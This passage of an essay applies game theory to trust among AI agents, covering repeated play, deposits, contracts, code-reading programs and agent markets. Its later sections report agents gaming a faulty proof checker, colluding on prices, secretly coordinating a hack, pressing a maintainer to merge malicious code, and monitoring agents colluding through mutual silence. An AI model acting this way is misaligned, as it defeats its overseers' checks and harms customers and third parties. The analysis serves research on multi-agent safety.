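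Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's. But copies can make the same choice without reasoning about each other. If a model habitually opens with cooperation, two copies will both do so, and an observer may think they have learned to trust each other. Vallinder and Hughes tested only groups that shared a model, so a shared habit could partly explain their results.

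Similarity can also lead to joint defection. Anthropic briefly mentions a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that could talk to each other settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a project the same name. When agents had to share a computer system that could handle only a few jobs at once, they all flooded it with requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

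Researchers can separate the effects of similarity and repetition by comparing copies of the same agent with agents from different companies, in both single and repeated games. If copies cooperate as much in single games as in repeated ones, the prospect of further dealings doesn't explain their cooperation.

### Is any of this trust?

An LLM agent can cooperate while predicting that its partner will defect. It can also defect while predicting cooperation, as GPT-4 did after being told in the prompt that its partner, a program, would cooperate. A stated expectation is therefore weak evidence of trust unless the agent also acts on it.

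A cooperative habit is equally weak evidence that agents learn to cooperate through repeated dealings. In a tournament that defectors came to dominate, GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent of moves when matches were likely to end at once. Its behaviour resembles that of Axelrod's programs, whose designers chose their opening move. Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperative tendencies may come from the training developers use to align models with human values. If so, the agents acquired the habit from that training rather than from dealing with one another.

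Reliance without checking comes closer to trust, particularly if trust means less monitoring, as it does for James and for Han and colleagues. But an agent may also fail to check because it doesn't notice any reason to. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar by comparing overlapping reports, but its instructions didn't tell it to. It used the reports to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. The Sonnet agents relied on a scout whose record should have made them less confident in it.

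Agents can also rely on each other too little. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, and each held some facts that the others lacked. The facts they shared pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups based on other models only 17 to 36 per cent. Either the agents didn't mention what only they knew, or the others didn't give it enough weight. Making agents more suspicious would help them with the lying scout, but would probably make this problem worse.

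An experiment could combine these measures by letting an agent give up points to check on its partner. Suppose a check takes 0.25 points and saves the agent 2 points if the partner was about to defect. Checking is worthwhile only if the agent puts the chance of cooperation below 87.5 per cent. An agent that reports a 95 per cent chance of cooperation but checks every time isn't acting on its stated estimate. One that reports a 50 per cent chance and never checks is relying on its partner out of habit or carelessness.

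The experimenters could then change only the partner's record, much as Bartling and colleagues changed what employers had seen. If a better record raised the agent's stated confidence, reduced its checking and made it cooperate more, the agent would trust its partner in the betting view's sense. To rule out the other explanations, the experimenters would also need a game that the model didn't recognise and a partner based on a different model.

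Even this wouldn't satisfy Baier, who holds that trust includes a readiness to feel betrayed. Some agents used moral language after the fight over the program. One based on Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself. But people often write such things after a quarrel, and a model trained on their writing could produce the same words without having the attitudes they express.

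The repeated-interaction account also assumes that a record of past dealings lasts until the next one. The miller remembers whether the carpenter delivered, but in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments an agent's memory ended with each match. Anthropic observes that agents today have no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Whoever runs an agent can give it a lasting memory, erase that memory or start a fresh copy, so whether two agents have a shared history depends on whoever runs them.

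## What can secure agreements among AI agents when no one is in charge?

Suppose a hospital and a clinic each use an AI agent to buy supplies. The hospital has too many gloves and the clinic has too many masks, so the agents agree to swap. Both ship on the same day, and either could send poor goods and keep the good ones. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 4 if both send good supplies and 2 if both send poor ones. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. No court will hear a dispute over a few boxes of gloves, and either owner may replace its agent tomorrow.

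### What each account requires

Repeated dealings can deter cheating only if a cheat loses something later. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the hospital and the clinic will want another swap. Before then, each has a 50 per cent chance of replacing its agent with one that has a new name and no memory. A cheat loses future cooperation only if the owners swap again and both still use the same agents, so δ is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.2. Cooperation requires a δ of at least 1/3, so each agent does better by sending poor goods, however much it trusts the other.

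Now suppose that the record of past swaps belongs to the owners, and each new agent inherits it. Punishment for cheating now continues after an owner replaces its agent, so δ rises to 0.8 and the trust threshold, 2(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), falls to 22 per cent. The threshold falls because the record now belongs to owners who will still be there next year, not because the agents have become more honest.

The agents must also be able to tell what their partners did. With a δ of 0.8, cooperation can survive if it takes four swaps to detect poor masks, but not if it takes five. And an agent must value later swaps. An agent instructed to cut this month's spending will act as if δ were zero, even if its owner hopes to trade for years.

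Enforcement depends on accurate inspection. Suppose each owner leaves a deposit of 3 points with an online marketplace, which inspects the goods and keeps the deposit if it judges them poor. It catches 60 per cent of poor shipments but also wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound ones, so a cheat loses 1.8 points on average and an honest trader loses 0.3. Only the difference deters cheating, so the expected sanction f is 1.5, and the confidence threshold 2 − f is 50 per cent. If the marketplace rejected 30 per cent of sound shipments, f would fall to 0.9 and the threshold would rise to 110 per cent, which no amount of confidence could meet.

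The deposit works because it is the owner's money, whereas a bad rating punishes nobody if the owner deletes the program the next day. The marketplace must be reliable too, since it could keep the deposits of honest traders.

A sanction and the prospect of further trade can also sustain cooperation together when neither is enough alone. With both included in the earlier calculation, an agent that cooperates with a constant defector loses 2 − f, and one that cooperates with a conditional cooperator gains (f + 3δ − 1)/(1 − δ). Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium whenever f + 3δ is at least 1.

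| Arrangement | δ | Expected sanction f | Confidence each agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable agents, no deposit | 0.2 | 0 | None is enough |
| One swap only, poor inspector | 0 | 0.9 | None is enough |
| Replaceable agents, poor inspector | 0.2 | 0.9 | Above 64% |
| One swap only, better inspector | 0 | 1.5 | Above 50% |
| Replaceable agents, better inspector | 0.2 | 1.5 | Above 27% |
| Records that follow the owners, no deposit | 0.8 | 0 | Above 22% |

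### Authorities that agents create

If there is no marketplace, the agents might set up an enforcer themselves. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) tested this with programs that learn from rewards, playing a game modelled on Hobbes's state of nature. He gave the programs a way to take account of their opponents' learning and let them vote on whether to have a sovereign. The sovereign changed the rewards for different actions, and the programs came to cooperate. But Long supplied both the vote and the sovereign's power over rewards, which leaves open Hobbes's harder problem of how a ruler gets such power.

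In *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), agents gained power by fighting. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. An agent could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. The victim could resist, or submit to the robber in return for protection from others. In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler.

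Dai and colleagues see this outcome as close to Hobbes's account, but their rules made it likely. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought its followers with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. Subordinates also couldn't refuse when their superior robbed them, which by itself would reduce fighting.

The agents' decisions to submit are puzzling too. They were told to submit only if they were sure they would rarely win a fight, but most agents had similar strength. An agent one standard deviation above average would beat an agent one standard deviation below average only about 60 per cent of the time. The agents that submitted may have read too much into a few defeats. Once they had submitted, they depended on the ruler to protect them and couldn't leave if it didn't.

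### Contracts that change the payoffs

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning programs agree on contracts without a ruler. Before a game starts, one program proposes a contract that moves reward between the players depending on what they do, and any player can veto it. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes that anyone who sends poor goods in return for sound ones must give the victim 2.1 points. A lone cheat would then get 2.9 points instead of 5, and its victim 2.1 instead of 0. Sending sound goods is now better whatever the other agent does. Both agents should sign, because they can expect 4 points each with the contract and only 2 without it.

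Christoffersen and colleagues proved that self-interested players who can observe everything and write any contract they like will reach the highest possible total payoff in every equilibrium that doesn't rest on empty threats. But the proposer may keep the whole gain. The hospital's agent, for example, could add a signing fee of 2 points, leaving the clinic with the 2 it would have had anyway and the hospital with 6.

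Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of two, four and eight programs. In one game, apples grew only if somebody cleaned a polluted river, and cleaning itself earned no reward. A program could use a contract to pay another to clean. With the researchers' training method, the programs did about as well as a single controller running all of them, and sometimes better.

Unlike a promise to pay, these contracts cannot be broken, because the game itself transfers the reward. Christoffersen and colleagues note that if players can only give each other rewards voluntarily, the equilibria stay the same, since a player who already has what it wanted has no reason to pay. Real purchasing agents would need someone to observe the goods and collect the 2.1 points. The agents would not have to trust each other, but both would have to trust whoever did this.

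### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described how two programs could cooperate in a single game without fines or reputation. Each owner submits a program that can read the other's code before it moves. The simplest such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this is stable because each owner gets 4 if both submit CliqueBot, while an owner who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 2. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs that neither owner gains by abandoning a program equilibrium.

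CliqueBot also removes the risk of being the only one to cooperate. It defects against a constant defector and gets 2 points, the same as another defector would. The loss L in the threshold formula is therefore zero, so the confidence its owner needs is also zero. But two constant defectors are also in equilibrium, so owners won't necessarily submit CliqueBot.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it accepts only exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two such agents, one written in C++ and the other in Python, that defect against each other even though they follow the same rule.

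DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", avoids this by cooperating only if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its partner will cooperate. Nobody can exploit it, because a valid proof can't be wrong about what the partner will do. Duclaux and colleagues report that two copies of DupocBot cooperate as long as they can search for long enough proofs. If a short proof existed that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so what it proved would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, turns this seemingly circular reasoning into an actual proof.

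An LLM is much harder to read because it consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can use them to prove that it will send sound gloves. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that have only partial information about each other, such as which company made the other program. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more information made more cooperation possible and made cooperation more likely to spread.

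A simple calculation suggests how accurately agents might need to identify their partners. Suppose conditional cooperators cooperate only with partners they believe are also conditional cooperators, and each agent identifies its partner correctly with probability a. If their mistakes are independent, two conditional cooperators average a² + a + 2 points each, while a constant defector averages 5 − 3a against one of them. Against a conditional cooperator, conditional cooperation therefore scores higher than constant defection when a is above about 65 per cent.

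Even if an agent reads another agent's code well, the other agent's owner might show one program and run another. The agents must trust whoever certifies that the code shown is the code in use, such as the maker of the chip it runs on.

### Deposits, software and registries

Buyers and sellers already use a simpler device called escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. A program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, can sometimes do the same job. It holds the money and releases it when certain conditions are met, so no single company has to hold it. This is one way to make a contract as hard to break as those Christoffersen and colleagues describe.

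An escrow program can check that a file has arrived or that a payment has cleared. It can't check whether a mask filters dust, so someone has to report the result, and that person could take a bribe. The agents must also trust the people who wrote the software and anyone who can change it. Escrow also ties up money, and a small, honest clinic may be unable to leave a large deposit for every trade.

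A registry that records how agents have behaved requires no deposits. But as with people, it is of little use if a cheat can rejoin under a new name. The owner of an AI agent can also keep the name and change the model behind it, so five hundred honest swaps by last month's model may be poor evidence about this month's. A registry could list each version separately, but every update would then make the agent a newcomer. It could instead hold the owner responsible for every version, which would give the owner a reason to test a new one before using it. Either way, traders must trust the registrar to identify owners correctly and to reject false reports, including praise from other agents that the same owner runs.

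### Do LLM agents punish free riders?

Many of these devices depend on a person or company outside the group. Agents could also enforce rules on one another, as people do in the punishment game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment, in which people chose between a community with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to its community's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among that community's members. In the community with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to add 1 token to another agent's total or remove 3 from it.

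| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the last round | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | Nearly 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium setting) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Every model used more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the reverse. Enforcing a rule in this game takes more tokens with rewards than with punishments. If all seven agents are in one community, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets back about 4.6 of them, so it loses about 15.4. To offset that loss with rewards, the other six would together have to give it about 15.4 tokens every round. If they each spent 1 token punishing a free rider instead, the free rider would lose 18 tokens, and they could stop once everyone contributed.

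GPT-4o agents almost never punished anyone, yet they all contributed more than 5 tokens, so they probably weren't contributing out of fear of punishment. Choosing the community with sanctions didn't guarantee high contributions either, since the o3-mini agents on the medium setting always chose it but gave little more than half of their tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason before answering cooperate less. The o1-mini agents often explained that contributing nothing would earn them the most. But the reasoning models all came from OpenAI, and two of the five versions played only one game, so the pattern may not hold for other reasoning models. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may cooperate more, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's experiment with conflicting goals. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't remove the sanctions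 afterwards, so their results don't show whether sanctions displace trust among agents as they can among people.

*Institutional AI* (2026) tested sanctions from outside the group. In a simulated market, LLM agents acting as sellers could collude to keep prices high. Telling them not to collude had no reliable effect. Collusion fell sharply when a separate program applied a published list of penalties.

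### A hundred agents and a faulty checker

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a study of what agents do when they find others cheating and have no way to punish them. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They could post on a public board, send each other private messages and study a shared library of accepted proofs. They were told not to cheat and that any submission that tried to would be rejected. An automatic checker decided which proofs to accept, and once it accepted one, that problem was closed to all the other agents.

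The agents had solved 37 problems honestly when one of them found a way to get false proofs past the checker. The false proofs went into the shared library, where other agents learned from them. Within about 27 minutes, the checker had accepted answers to all 34 remaining problems.

| What the agents did | Share of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Cheated | 9% |
| Cheated after first following the rules | 5% |
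| Objected | 24% |
| Didn't notice the cheating | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 objected, although nobody had asked them to. Some examined suspicious proofs and warned the others, while others filed complaints, suggested better checks or argued that the cheats should lose their credit. At least two stopped working in protest. But the objectors couldn't remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone. They could only report the cheats, and nobody was reading the reports while the experiment ran.

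The threat in the instructions stopped working once agents saw that nothing happened to cheats. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent that had first refused to cheat decided that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Hobbes would have predicted this result when f is zero. The rule that closed each problem after one accepted proof made matters worse, because an honest agent could lose the problem it was working on to a cheat.

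Monitoring reassured the users of the fisheries and pastures Ostrom studied, but here it showed agents that others were cheating and getting away with it. This led some agents to object and others to cheat too. All of them ran on the same model, so sharing a model evidently doesn't ensure that agents will keep or break a rule together.

The Next Web adds that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs. But complaining is easier than enforcing, and the study doesn't show whether the objectors would have given up much of their own credit to punish cheats. It also doesn't show whether they would have punished the right agents, which people in the punishment game don't always do.

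### Proposals for agent markets

The DeepMind researchers drew on Ostrom's work for a remedy. The Indian Express reports that they recommend graduated sanctions, a say for the agents in making the rules, and communication channels that people can monitor. They oppose cutting off communication because agents without an approved channel may build a hidden one. The objectors had also used the shared library and private messages to expose the cheating, so closing those channels would have hindered them too.

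Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, explain why making each agent trustworthy may not be enough. They imagine a hundred fishing boats warned to turn back because whales are nearby. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with the catch. The obedient captains will find it harder to turn back next time. Bariach and Law fear a "digital state of nature" in which well-behaved agents lose out to others, and argue for putting as much effort into the conditions agents work under as into the agents themselves.

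In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that people design markets for AI agents before they emerge unplanned. They favour keeping some separation between these markets and the human economy, so that trouble in the agent markets spreads less easily. In these markets, agents could bid for scarce resources in auctions and carry digital credentials that other agents can verify. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by several of the same researchers, adds audits, reputation systems and human oversight. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, focuses on linking an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them, and on ways to detect and undo harm.

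These proposals would supply most of what the hospital and the clinic lack. Credentials and reputations would raise δ, and audits and penalties would raise f. But someone has to run the market, and that operator would know every trader's record and could exclude anyone. The judge at the medieval fair had less power over traders who could take their business elsewhere, and the operator would have less power over traders who could also take their records.

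### When cooperation is the problem

Agents can also use the trust between them against people. The sellers in Anthropic's price experiment cooperated very well with each other at their customers' expense. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson describes several cases outside simulations. In one, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another, agents from Anthropic worked together while pressing the maintainer of a free software project to accept malicious code. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that some of the OpenAI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for the others, a sacrifice people might admire in a human team.

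Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma as collusion because the agents they have in mind are meant to check each other's work for developers. Suppose two agents review each other's code every day, and each can report the other's faults or keep quiet. Each would most like to report the other without being reported, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor δ of 0.8, they can sustain their silence indefinitely.

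The formula for securing cooperation can also be used to prevent it. A bonus b for every report works like a negative sanction, so silence is an equilibrium only while 3δ − b is at least 1. If δ is 0.8, a bonus above 1.4 points ends that equilibrium, though it may also encourage false reports. Alternatively, the developer can lower δ below 1/3 by giving each agent a new partner every day and erasing its memory of previous ones. That would suit a pair of code reviewers but not the swap between the hospital and the clinic, whose agents need the same partners and a lasting record to keep each other honest.
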